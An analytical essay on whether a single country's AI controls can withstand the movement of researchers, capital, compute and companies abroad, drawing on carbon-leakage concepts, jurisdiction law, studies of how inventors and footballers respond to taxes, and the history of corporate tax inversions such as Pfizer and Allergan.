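# Can national AI controls survive the mobility of researchers and capital?

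## What can move, and how far a country's law reaches

National controls on artificial intelligence (AI) are laws and orders by which a single government limits who may build, sell, export or work on AI systems. They include safety rules for developers, bans on new data centres, limits on sales of advanced chips, and rules on where researchers may go and whom they may work for. One of the most common objections to these controls is that a country that restricts AI work by itself drives that work abroad and gains nothing.

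People who make the objection mean different things by it. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, warns in the university's March 2026 article *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may take their work to a country with fewer restrictions. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, is thinking of rivals who never had to move. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. Sacks responded that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

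Trump has acted on the argument. In May 2026 he cancelled an executive order on testing new AI models hours before the signing ceremony, saying that nothing should get in the way of the American lead over China (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). He signed a slimmer version two weeks later. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed a slowdown in September, Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded part of the objection in calling for the slowdown. He said that one company stopping alone would not be enough, and asked for standards coordinated by democratic governments and for negotiations with China.

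In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects its three assumptions: that a burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation badly, and that the lead makes the country safer. Against the first, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. That is a good argument against giving up safety for speed, but it is also a problem for a government that wants to act alone, because capabilities that spread within months will also reach countries where its rules do not apply.

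Sheehan answers the objection with the example of China, which has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a model to give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of a set of sensitive questions before public release. Some companies waited months for approval, and others switched from generative AI to industrial uses. Sheehan attributes China's progress mostly to capital, researchers and computing power, not to the rules. The example shows that an industry can grow under strict rules on what the public may use. It is weaker evidence about a ban on the research itself, since the Chinese rules left companies free to train the strongest models they could.

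### People, money, compute, companies and knowledge

How easily work escapes a rule depends on what has to move. Money usually moves fastest. An investor can fund a foreign company in days, and some kinds of fundraising are barely tied to a place. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines sales of digital tokens after July 2017, when the American securities regulator signalled that it would apply its law to them. The sales were open to buyers anywhere, so an issuer could move to Europe at little cost. The paper treats a shift to Europe as the natural consequence if the American action deterred issuers, but acknowledges that the pattern might have other explanations.

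People move more slowly. A researcher needs a visa, a job offer and often a partner willing to move too, and a laboratory's output can depend on a team that would have to move together. Government policies in both the country a researcher leaves and the one they move to also affect these moves. In April 2026 testimony, Lohn (2026) describes China drawing AI researchers with rewards, through the Thousand Talents Program, and with coercion, through Operation Fox Hunt. Lohn adds that American policies that repelled foreign researchers helped the Chinese effort.

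Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, can move abroad in two ways. A company can send a job over a network to a foreign data centre almost at once, if there is spare capacity to rent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about taxes on data centres, which may lead firms that can move to change where they train and run their models. Companies can also build new capacity abroad, but this takes land, a power supply, chips and usually years. The amount of work they can move quickly is therefore limited by the capacity that already exists elsewhere.

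A company combines all these things, and they can move separately. Its owners can register a new parent company abroad in weeks without moving any employees. Moving the laboratory takes far longer, and the company may lose staff, customers and suppliers.

Knowledge differs from the other things that can move because it can be copied while the original stays where it is. Publication is the extreme case. Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, the numbers that encode a trained model. After such a release, anyone may be able to run the model, and American regulators have no direct means of recalling it. But much of what a laboratory knows is not in any file. Experience of which training methods fail, or how to keep thousands of chips working together, tends to travel with the people who have it. So a rule that does little to contain published knowledge may do more to contain unpublished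 knowledge.

### Four responses that can defeat a rule

*Relocation* happens when the same people, company or equipment move to another country and carry on there. It is the response Marwala describes, and the easiest to see, because something leaves one country and appears in another.

*Replacement* happens when rivals abroad do more of what the rule stops at home, and it doesn't require anything to move. The rivals win the customers, hire the graduates or buy the chips that the restricted companies no longer can. A government that watched only for departing companies would miss it. Replacement is also easy to overstate, because most foreign rivals were growing before the rule and would have kept growing without it.

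In a *paper move*, a company changes its legal or tax home while its staff and equipment stay put. Whether this matters depends on how the government wrote the rule. The company escapes a tax on companies with a domestic headquarters, but a ban on running large data centres within the country still applies to it because its data centre is still there.

*Hidden continuation* is activity that carries on inside the country out of the government's sight, as some Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021. Official figures then overstate the decline. In AI, a small team improving an algorithm on rented chips is much harder to detect than a data centre drawing as much power as a town.

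### The leakage rate

The word for work that escapes abroad comes from climate policy, where economists worried that a carbon tax in one group of countries would push factories into others. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for AI:

leakage rate = activity that appears abroad because of the rule ÷ activity that the rule stops at home

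If a rule stops 100 units of activity at home and causes 40 units to reappear abroad, leakage is 40 per cent and the net worldwide cut is 60 units. At 100 per cent leakage, the rule has only moved the work, which is the outcome predicted in the objection. Above 100 per cent, the rule has increased the activity worldwide.

Much of the difficulty in estimating leakage comes from the words "because of the rule". Work that foreign companies would have done anyway does not count, so an estimate has to consider what would have happened without the rule. Work that continues in secret also distorts the figure. If 20 of the 100 units carry on in secret, the rule has really stopped 80, so the same 40 units abroad make the leakage rate 50 per cent and the net cut 40. A move that exists only on paper may stop no activity at all, in which case the ratio has no meaning and the government loses revenue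 or authority.

Carbon leakage also happens in two ways, and both have a counterpart in AI. Higher energy prices at home push production abroad, and lower demand at home reduces the world price of fuel, so other countries burn more of it. Similarly, a country that stopped its companies from buying AI chips would leave more chips, perhaps at lower prices, for buyers elsewhere.

Estimates of carbon leakage vary widely. Among the studies the IPCC reviewed, one model of the Kyoto Protocol put leakage at 10.5 per cent, with a range from 5 to 15, and a similar model put it at 11. Another gave between 25 and 130 per cent. The high results came from assuming that larger producers have lower costs, that a few firms behave strategically, and that firms' products are interchangeable. The panel thought such outcomes unlikely in practice, because transport costs, local market conditions and differences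 between products favour local production, and because sectors such as power generation can hardly move. These reasons apply less well to AI in some respects, since sending a model's answers across a border costs almost nothing and frontier development favours scale. But data centres, like power stations, are hard to move, at least for the first few years.

Leakage does not measure everything that worries Sacks and Trump. If a rule slows American companies while Chinese companies continue as before, leakage is zero but the American lead still shrinks. A government may reasonably care about both leakage and its lead, but evidence about one does not settle questions about the other.

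Economists use a different measure, the *elasticity*, to estimate how inventors respond to income tax. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one per cent. Here the other quantity is the *net-of-tax rate*, the share of an extra unit of income that a person keeps, or one minus the tax rate. If the tax rate rises from 40 to 46 per cent, the net-of-tax rate falls from 60 to 54 per cent, a fall of a tenth. With an elasticity of 0.5, the number of people who stay would fall by about five per cent.

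### What a law can attach to

How vulnerable a rule is to any of these responses depends on what connects it to the people it binds. International lawyers separate a country's power to make law for someone from its power to enforce that law. The power to make law is broad. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for judges, lists five grounds for it, among them conduct within the territory, conduct by the country's nationals and threats to its security. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, describes a more basic test behind these grounds, a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates. For work that can move, four connections matter most.

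The simplest basis for a country's legal authority is territory. A ban on large data centres applies to everyone who runs one in the country, including foreigners, but not to data centres abroad. Lawyers extend the principle to conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, so a government could claim authority over a foreign laboratory whose system harmed its citizens, though exercising that authority is harder than claiming it.

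A law can instead apply to people and companies wherever they go. American tax law covers citizens wherever they live, and some American trade restrictions also bind citizens, residents and American corporations abroad. A researcher covered by such a rule therefore remains bound by it after moving abroad, unless they give up the legal status that triggers it. A company can change its nationality more easily, because nationality often depends on where the company is registered, so it may be able to escape the rule by re-registering in another country without moving its operations.

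Market access is a third hook, because a country can bind anyone who sells there, wherever the seller is based. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies to providers who place AI systems on the Union's market, whether or not they are established there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some readers see the Act's scope provisions as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* similarly favours taxing consumption because consumers are harder to move than servers. Market-access rules are only as strong as a seller's desire for the country's customers, and they do not reach a developer who never sells there.

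Finally, a country can control supplies that others need. An export control requires government permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and Cremean (2026) describes American controls as also covering services, information and money. According to the American Action Forum, these controls spread from chips to chipmaking equipment, with Dutch and Japanese help from 2022, then to remote use of chips through cloud services, and in 2026 to Anthropic's most advanced models. Such controls are powerful because substitutes are scarce. In congressional testimony, Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei will make only one or two per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. China has similar power over other countries because it refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according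 to Lawfare.

Controls on supplies can also keep a company from leaving. According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, moving controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export even when the owner stays the same, so a departing company would need permission to take them. American law also treats some conversations as exports. Under the doctrine of deemed exports, which ChinaTalk discusses, the government can require a licence before a foreign national inside the country receives a controlled item. The Biden administration generally exempted most controls on emerging technology from this requirement because it feared the effect on American business.

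Lawyers dispute how far the supply principle extends. Ryngaert doubts that clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account is enough to bring a foreign transaction under American law.

Enforcement is much narrower than any of this and is, in the American Society of International Law's words, "primarily territorial". The United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, and its officers may not make arrests in another country without that country's consent. In 1911 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state could punish someone for acts done elsewhere that caused harm within it, "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power". In practice, a government's hold on someone who has left depends on what that person still has or wants in the country, such as property, relatives, customers, supplies or the freedom to return. China recently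 tested such a hold when it ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI company that had moved to Singapore.

### What it means for a control to survive

A control survives if it still achieves its purpose after people and companies respond to it. Controls have different purposes, so the same movement can defeat one without affecting another.

How much a safety rule achieves despite leakage depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. For harms that add up, such as fraud using AI tools, a leakage rate of 40 per cent still leaves a worthwhile gain. If a single system would be dangerous to everyone, one laboratory building it abroad is enough to undo the rule, which then only delays the danger. That delay may be worth having, particularly if others use it to prepare.

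An export control has a narrower aim, which is to keep certain goods or knowledge from a named rival. Most other movement doesn't undermine it. An American chip design company could move its engineers to the Netherlands without harming the policy, provided Dutch law kept the chips from the same buyers. The control could also fail with nobody moving, if the rival bought chips through a third country or learned to do without them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that something like the latter is happening. Controls have limited the computing power of Chinese companies, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek has produced highly competitive models by making its methods more efficient.

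Restrictions on talent, meaning rules on where researchers may go and for whom they may work, fail if the knowledge leaves the country. The number of researchers who emigrate is a poor measure of how much knowledge leaves, because a researcher who stays can still publish a method or explain it on a call, and one who emigrates after years away from the leading laboratories may have little to pass on.

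Some measures mix these purposes. In June 2026 the American government banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar reports that it used export control law because the country had no AI safety law. To work as an export control, the order only had to keep the models from foreign users, but to work as a safety measure, it also needed nobody else to offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

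## Top inventors and income taxes

Governments have changed their top income tax rates many times since the 1970s, and patent offices have recorded where inventors lived throughout. Economists have combined the tax and patent data to measure how readily talented people leave a country that taxes them more heavily than others do. A tax on pay differs from a restriction on work in ways that matter a good deal for AI, but the tax evidence has the advantage of covering well over a million inventors in eight countries.

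The central study is *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016.

### How patents reveal who moves

Patents list their inventors' names and home addresses, so they often show where an inventor has lived over time. Akcigit and colleagues used American patent office records in which other researchers had worked out which entries belong to the same person. They followed inventors in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Canada, Switzerland and Italy from 1977 to 2000, stopping in 2000 because newer patents had had too little time to collect citations. The records omit nationality, so the team treated the country where an inventor first appears as home. Their main sample contains only employees whose companies own the patents. These employees earn mostly salary and bonuses,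 so income tax is the main tax on their pay.

Few inventors move to another country. Over an average of 12 years in the records, 4.6 per cent of top inventors changed country at least once, compared with 0.7 per cent of those outside the top five per cent.

Akcigit and colleagues identified top inventors by how often later patents cited their work, a rough sign of a patent's value. For each year, they added up the citations to everything an inventor had patented before that year, then ranked inventors within three regions with similar patenting habits (the United States, Japan, and Europe with Canada). The average inventor in the top one per cent collected 1,019 citations over a lifetime, and the median inventor 11. Inventors with more citations also earned more. In American administrative data, inventors aged 40 to 50 with 300 citations earned close to $700,000 a year on average, and those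 with 100 citations about $350,000.

A harder problem is that an inventor's choice depends on what they would earn in countries where they don't live, which nobody can observe. The economists estimated it from what they could see. They let each country reward citations differently, and let that reward change over time and vary between six fields of technology. They also took account of how many patents a country already had in the inventor's field, its distance from the inventor's home, whether the two countries share a language, and the general pull of home. In their model, an inventor chooses a country afresh each year by comparing

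value of a country = a × log(share of pay kept after tax) + a × log(pay there) + other attractions

The number *a* measures how strongly after-tax pay influences the choice.

However, taxes rarely change alone. A government that cuts its top rate may also spend more on research or loosen regulations, and either could attract inventors. Slightly less successful inventors therefore serve as the comparison group. They face the same economy and research policy in the same country and year, but fewer of them earn enough to pay the top rate. If the number of top inventors rises more than the number in the comparison group after a tax cut, the tax cut is the most likely reason for the difference.

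Choosing the comparison group involves a compromise. Inventors ranked in the top five to ten per cent closely resemble the stars, but many of them also pay the top rate, so the comparison understates the effect. Inventors who were in the top quarter at some other point in their careers pay the top rate less often but resemble the stars less. Akcigit and colleagues therefore report results for several groups.

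### Russia, the United States and Denmark

They also studied three events that suddenly changed inventors' options. Before 1991, Soviet citizens could hardly emigrate, so foreign tax rates could have little effect on them. International patent applications, which do record nationality, show no Russian inventors in the Western countries studied before the Soviet collapse. Afterwards, more of them went to countries with low top tax rates. The economists then used names to identify inventors of Russian origin in the American records. Among the top one per cent, the elasticity rose from 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, to 1.15. For the lower half, it hardly changed, going from 0.37 to 0.35.

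The American tax reform of 1986 cut the top rate from 50 to 28 per cent. Akcigit and colleagues estimated what would have happened without it by building a "synthetic" United States, a weighted mix of other countries that matched the American trend before the reform. The number of foreign inventors in the United States from the top one per cent grew by 6.8 per cent a year before the reform and 16.4 per cent a year after it, while growth among foreigners ranked in the top 10 to 25 per cent fell from 12.7 to 11.3 per cent. The implied elasticity is about 3, far above the study's main estimates, but it comes from one reform and a comparison that relies heavily on Canada and Switzerland.

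A 1992 Danish reform, which also covered income from 1991, let foreign researchers and other highly paid foreigners pay a flat tax of 30 per cent, later 25, for three years, when the ordinary top rate was above 60. The share of foreigners among Denmark's inventors rose relative to a synthetic control for Denmark, with an elasticity of 0.7. The Danish data did not allow inventors to be ranked by citations, so this figure covers both star inventors and those who had less to gain from the scheme.

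Population records show a larger response among high earners. Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2013), in *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, found that Denmark's tax scheme for highly paid foreigners doubled their number relative to foreigners who earned slightly too little to qualify. They estimated a migration elasticity of between 1.5 and 2. They also found that the foreigners' pay before tax fell, which suggests that employers kept part of the benefit. In VoxEU's *Migration and wage effects of taxing top earners*, they argue that such schemes set one country's interest against the world's, because a country gains people whom others lose.

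### How large the response is

Akcigit and colleagues' main estimates combine all eight countries and every change in the top tax rate. Depending on the comparison group, the elasticity is 0.02 or 0.03 for top inventors living in their home country and 0.63, 0.84 or 1.04 for those living abroad. The highest figures come from the comparison with the lowest-ranked group, which the tax affects least.

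Suppose a country has 1,000 domestic and 200 foreign top inventors and raises its top tax rate from 40 to 50 per cent. The net-of-tax rate falls by a sixth, from 60 to 50 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.03, the country loses half a per cent of its domestic inventors, or about 5 people. With an elasticity of 1, it loses a sixth of its foreign inventors, or about 33 people. Foreigners account for almost nine-tenths of the loss, although they are only a sixth of the group.

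Part of this gap follows from the arithmetic of the model, in which

elasticity = a × (1 − probability of choosing the country)

Someone who is 98 per cent likely to live at home has only a 2 per cent chance of living elsewhere, so even a strong response to tax changes the likelihood of living at home by only a tiny percentage. The chance that the same person picks any particular foreign country is small, so the foreign elasticity is nearly equal to *a*. Akcigit and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that simple correlations between countries, which don't depend on the model, show the same pattern, with 0.08 for inventors at home and 0.47 for foreigners among the top quarter.

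The domestic elasticity also varies widely between countries. It is 0.003 in the United States and 0.01 in Japan, which dominate the records, but 0.12 in France, 0.31 in Canada and 0.37 in Britain. With the British figure, the country in the example would lose about 62 of its own inventors instead of 5. The average of 0.03 therefore overstates the likely losses for the United States and Japan and understates them for the other three countries.

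There are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The data show an inventor's address only in years when they apply for a patent, although filling in the gaps changes the results little. When Akcigit and colleagues ranked inventors by number of patents instead of by citations, the effect of tax on the top group disappeared. They find this reassuring because it means the result doesn't come from seeing prolific inventors more often. But it also means the estimates depend heavily on citations being the right guide to who pays the top rate. European patent records give similar elasticities with the lowest-ranked comparison group, 0.02 for domestic inventors and 0.76 for foreign ones. With the top five to ten per cent as the comparison, the foreign figure drops to 0.14 and is no longer distinguishable from zero, perhaps because more of that group pays the top rate in Europe.

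### Why the employer matters

Three-quarters of the employed inventors worked for multinational companies, and these inventors responded more to tax differences than the rest. This is probably because a multinational can transfer employees to another of its offices, and its employees get to know colleagues abroad who can help them find a job. The difference is modest and only just passes a loose test of statistical significance. It disappears when the economists count only moves from which the inventor did not return.

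The concentration of research has a much stronger effect. For each company and year, Akcigit and colleagues calculated what share of its patents came from inventors in each country. The larger a country's share, the less its tax rate affected whether the company's inventors lived there. Taken at face value, their coefficients imply that the top rate no longer affects whether a top inventor lives in a country once about two-thirds of the company's patents come from there. This result also holds for lasting moves.

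Akcigit and colleagues can't tell whether inventors or their companies are responsible for this pattern. Inventors may accept a higher tax to be near the main laboratory, where they have the best chance of promotion. Companies may also place their best people there for reasons unrelated to income tax. Either way, a modest difference in pay does not draw inventors away from a country that hosts most of their company's research. Such a country also attracts people from elsewhere. California has had relatively high taxes for decades and still attracts scientists, because so many companies in their fields are already there.

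### Star scientists and footballers

The California example comes from Moretti and Wilson's *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), a study of moves between American states. They defined a star as a scientist in the top five per cent by number of patents over the previous ten years, and used patent addresses from 1977 to 2010 to find where each one lived. They then compared changes in the flow of stars between each pair of states with changes in the gap between the two states' taxes. Comparing each pair with itself over time removes the effect of permanent attractions such as the weather or Silicon Valley.

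Moretti and Wilson's elasticity of 1.8 describes the flow of movers, which is small next to the number of scientists living in a state. A one per cent rise in after-tax income increases that number by about 0.4 per cent a year for as long as the advantage lasts. New York cut its top rate from 7.5 to 6.85 per cent in 2006, which raised after-tax income at the top by about 0.6 per cent. Their estimates imply that the state gained three star scientists a year, or 30 over ten years, on top of the 1,118 it already had.

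This is a far larger response than the one Akcigit and colleagues found among inventors in their home countries. Moretti and Wilson point to the greater difficulty of crossing a national border. A scientist who moves from New York to Texas needs no visa, speaks the same language, stays in the same federal tax and pension systems and may keep the same employer. A partner can look for work there straight away. In 2006 alone, 6.5 per cent of star scientists changed state, more than the share of top inventors who changed country in about 12 years. On this evidence, a state that restricted AI work would lose more researchers than the country would under the same federal rule.

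Scientists in companies responded to personal income tax, while those in universities and government did not. Moretti and Wilson suggest that colleagues and academic prestige may matter more to the second group. Their main result has a weakness, because the effect of personal income tax was no longer positive when they allowed for everything else that happened in a scientist's state of origin in a given year.

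Footballers are the most mobile group that economists have studied. Kleven, Landais and Saez (2012), in *Taxation and International Migration of Superstars*, followed players in the top leagues of 14 western European countries from 1985 to 2008. Until the European Court of Justice's Bosman ruling of December 1995, clubs could field no more than three foreigners in European competitions, and could demand a fee for a player whose contract had ended. Under those rules, the share of foreign players had no relation to tax rates. After the ruling it rose almost everywhere, and rose most in low-tax countries. Kleven and colleagues put the elasticity at about 1 for foreign players and 0.15 for domestic ones. The estimates from before and after the ruling are too imprecise for their difference to be statistically significant.

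Spain's "Beckham law" let foreign workers who arrived from 2004 pay a flat 24 per cent income tax, when the ordinary top rate was 45 per cent. Only those who had not been tax residents of Spain in the previous ten years qualified. The share of eligible foreign footballers who came to play in Spain rose by about half, while the share of ineligible ones changed as it did in the comparison countries.

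The foreign elasticities for footballers and inventors are about the same. The domestic elasticities differ mainly because about 90% of footballers play in their home country, while the inventor estimates imply that about 98% of top inventors live in theirs. Kleven and colleagues regard their footballer results as an upper limit for workers in general, because footballers earn most of their lifetime income in a few years and need few country-specific skills.

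The football study also shows what can happen when the number of jobs is limited, as it is in a league with a fixed number of clubs and limited room in each squad. Lower taxes on foreigners attracted better foreign players, who displaced domestic players and weaker foreigners.

These results come from unusual occupations. In a review of the research, *Taxation and Migration*, Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2020) warned that elasticities vary with the group, the size of the country or state, how much governments coordinate their taxes, and policies unrelated to tax. The Russian inventors and the footballers before Bosman illustrate the last point, since taxes could have little influence when legal barriers kept people from moving. *Do European top earners react to labour taxation through migration* raises the related objection that estimates for a few occupations may not apply to all high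 earners.

### From inventors to AI researchers

Leading AI researchers resemble the inventors in that they earn a great deal and many work for multinationals. The number a country lost would depend heavily on the share who are foreign, as it does for inventors. Akcigit and colleagues report that 57 per cent of Microsoft's inventors in the United States were foreign. If the 1,200 people in the worked example were half domestic and half foreign, the country would lose about 103 of them to the same tax rise, instead of 38.

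Akcigit and colleagues studied salaried employees, whereas leading AI researchers often receive much of their pay in shares. Shares that researchers would forfeit by resigning tie them more to a company than to a country. If the company opens a laboratory abroad, they can move there and keep the shares. Shares also produce large gains when sold, which gives researchers a reason to move to a lower-tax country shortly beforehand. Taxes on wealth can add to that incentive. But a rule that reduces the company's value lowers its researchers' pay wherever they live, and they could escape the loss only by joining another company.

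There are few frontier AI companies, and one that does most of its research in a single country has the hold on its staff that Akcigit and colleagues describe. A researcher who leaves alone gives up colleagues and a place near the centre of the work. But the estimates cover people who moved one at a time while most of their colleagues stayed. If a company moved its main laboratory, the same attachments would give its researchers a reason to follow, and a country could lose hundreds of them through one decision.

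Dependence on compute should also discourage researchers from moving. Someone who joins a foreign company with few chips can run fewer experiments and is worth less to it. Foreign companies can therefore use only a limited number of researchers, and newcomers might displace local staff, much as foreign footballers displaced local players. Research abroad would then improve without expanding. Compute ties researchers to a country less than a physical laboratory does, because they can use chips in another country over a network if the rules allow it.

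Evidence about income taxes applies least directly to rules on the research itself. Suppose a government bans a type of AI research, and the researchers affected can find other work at home for 30 per cent less pay. If they cared only about pay, the ban would act like a tax that cut their take-home pay by 30 per cent. Elasticities of 0.03 and 1 would then imply that about one per cent of the domestic researchers and 30 per cent of the foreign ones would leave. But many researchers also care about what they work on. The university scientists who did not respond to income taxes in Moretti and Wilson's study might well have left over a ban on their research.

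A ban could also remove the advantage of concentration. People accept higher taxes to stay near a company's main laboratory because the work is there. If the government stops the work, everyone the ban covers loses that reason to stay, and a country that still allows the work offers a better career. A rule that requires safety tests or delays a product's release leaves most of the research where it was. The low rate of departure among domestic inventors is therefore a better guide to the effects of such a rule than to those of a ban.

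## Companies that move their tax home

American companies have cut their taxes through corporate inversions, in which an American company arranges for a foreign company to become its parent and the whole group takes the foreign company's tax home. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017), the first was in 1983, when the engineering company McDermott International moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama but kept its headquarters in Houston. The office counted 60 inversions by the end of 2015.

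### What a foreign parent was worth

Until 2018 the United States taxed its companies at 35 per cent on profits earned anywhere in the world, with a credit for foreign taxes. Companies could postpone the American tax on most foreign profits until they brought the money home. A group with a foreign parent owed American tax only on what it earned in the United States. An inversion therefore freed future foreign profits from American tax. It also helped a group use profits it already held abroad, for example by having a foreign subsidiary lend the money to the new parent.

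American profits became easier to move as well. Suppose a foreign parent lends its American subsidiary $1 billion at 5 per cent interest. The subsidiary deducts the $50 million of annual interest from its taxable profit, which saves $17.5 million at the 35 per cent rate. If the parent's country taxes the interest at 12.5 per cent, the parent pays $6.25 million. The group saves $11.25 million a year through this arrangement, which tax lawyers call earnings stripping.

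The Congressional Budget Office found that, among companies that made a profit both before and after inverting, worldwide tax fell on average from 29 to 18 per cent of earnings. The average company's American tax expense fell by about $65 million in the first year and its foreign tax expense rose by about $20 million, which suggests that some profits had moved from American to foreign tax returns. Results varied widely, and some companies' rates rose. When a company inverted, its shareholders usually owed tax on the gain in their shares, even if they did not want to sell, and the company could lose government contracts.

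### Pfizer and Allergan

In November 2015 the New York drug company Pfizer agreed to combine with Allergan, a smaller drug company with its headquarters in Dublin. The deal was worth about $160 billion, and Fortune (2015) described it as the largest inversion ever. In its announcement, Pfizer (2015) set out a transaction in which, on paper, Allergan acquired Pfizer:

1. Allergan would split its shares, so that its shareholders had 11.3 for each one they held before.
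2. A subsidiary of Allergan would merge into Pfizer, making Pfizer a subsidiary of Allergan's Irish parent company.
3. Pfizer's shareholders would exchange each of their shares for one in the Irish parent, or take cash, up to a total of $12 billion.
4. The Irish parent would change its name to Pfizer plc.

The group's legal home and "principal executive offices" would be in Ireland, but its operational headquarters would stay in New York, and its shares would trade on the New York Stock Exchange under Pfizer's old symbol. Pfizer's chief executive would run the group, and all 11 of Pfizer's directors would sit on the 15-member board. Pfizer's former shareholders would own about 56 per cent of the group.

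Pfizer expected the merged group to pay tax at 17 or 18 per cent, compared with its own rate of around 25 per cent. It also gave commercial reasons for the merger, including more than $2 billion of savings over three years and a larger range of drugs in development. But the merger agreement let the companies terminate the deal if tax law changed unfavourably, and they did so within five months.

### Counting the owners

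The clause mattered because Congress and the Treasury had been tightening the law on inversions since 2004. Before then, a company could invert without a foreign partner by setting up its own subsidiary in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, which had no corporate income tax, and having the subsidiary acquire it. Congress ended this with section 7874 of the tax code, *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*, which uses a test based on ownership rather than place of registration. The test is the share of the new foreign parent that the American company's former shareholders hold because of their old shares.

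| Former shareholders' stake | Treatment under American tax law |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent or more | The foreign parent counts as an American company, so the move saves no tax. |
| At least 60 but under 80 per cent | The parent counts as foreign. For ten years the American company cannot use past losses and most credits against tax on gains from moving assets out. |
| Under 60 per cent | The parent counts as foreign, and section 7874 imposes no penalty. |

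These limits do not apply to a group with substantial business activities in its new home country. The Treasury at first accepted a tenth of the group's activity as substantial, but raised the threshold to a quarter in 2012, after several companies had used the exemption to move to Britain. A group now needs a quarter of its employees, payroll, tangible assets and income in the new country, and few American multinationals have that much in any one foreign country.

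The remaining route was to merge with a foreign company of the right size. If a deal uses only shares, an American company worth *A* that merges with a foreign one worth *F* leaves its shareholders with a stake of

*A* ÷ (*A* + *F*)

The foreign partner must be worth more than a quarter as much as the American company to get under 80 per cent, and more than two-thirds as much to get under 60 per cent.

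Companies responded by adjusting the sizes of the two merging firms. *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (Marples and Gravelle, 2021), a report for Congress, describes foreign partners enlarged by bank deposits and American companies that shrank themselves by paying unusually large dividends before the merger. In September 2014 the Treasury told companies to leave the deposits and the dividends out of the calculation. It also began to tax the loans that inverted groups had used to reach their old foreign profits. New rules in November 2015, days before the Pfizer announcement, covered deals that left the foreign company's shareholders with 20 to 40 per cent of the merged company, as *$160B deal to combine Pfizer and Allergan raises outcry* (Associated Press, 2015) explained. Allergan's shareholders were to have 44 per cent, above that range.

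Allergan, however, owed much of its size to American companies. It had begun as Actavis, an American drug maker that became Irish in 2013 by merging with a smaller Irish company, Warner Chilcott. Actavis bought the American company Forest Laboratories in 2014 for $25 billion, according to the American Action Forum. In 2015 it bought another American company, Allergan, and took its name. On 4 April 2016 the Treasury announced that it would disregard any part of a foreign company's value that came from American companies it had acquired in the previous three years. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Issues Inversion Regulations and Proposed Earnings Stripping Regulations* (2016) argued that a foreign company should not be able to grow by buying one American company after another until it was big enough to combine with a larger one.

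Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group that Marples and Gravelle cite, estimated that the rule would raise the Pfizer shareholders' counted stake from 56 to roughly 70 per cent. That would require the Treasury to disregard nearly half of Allergan's value. The merged company would still have counted as foreign but fallen into the penalised middle band, where the 2014 limits on loans applied. Those limits would have been expensive for Pfizer, which had $73 billion of foreign earnings in 2012 on which it had not paid American tax.

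The Treasury also proposed to treat some loans within a group as shares, which would end the deduction for interest on them. The proposal did not apply to loans that paid for real investment, such as a new factory. Two days after the announcement, Pfizer (2016) said that the Treasury's actions had driven the decision to end the merger. Pfizer reimbursed Allergan $150 million for expenses.

### What happened to inversions

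Companies announced ten inversions in the first nine months of 2014, before the Treasury's first notice, and completed only four of them. Public criticism and ordinary disagreements over terms ended some of the others, so the notice does not explain all the failures. Companies still proposed at least 14 more inversions between the notice and January 2017, completing five in 2015 and six in 2016.

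However, Marples and Gravelle report that the value of acquisitions of American businesses by companies in Ireland, a favourite destination for inversions, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. The Pfizer deal does not explain the fall, because it was never completed and so is not in the figures.

Blocking inversions led some companies to sell themselves to foreign companies instead. Three of the six companies that cancelled inversions announced in 2014 did this. The Congressional Budget Office points out that a foreign takeover saves tax in a similar way but is more likely to move work out of the country, because Americans lose control of the company.

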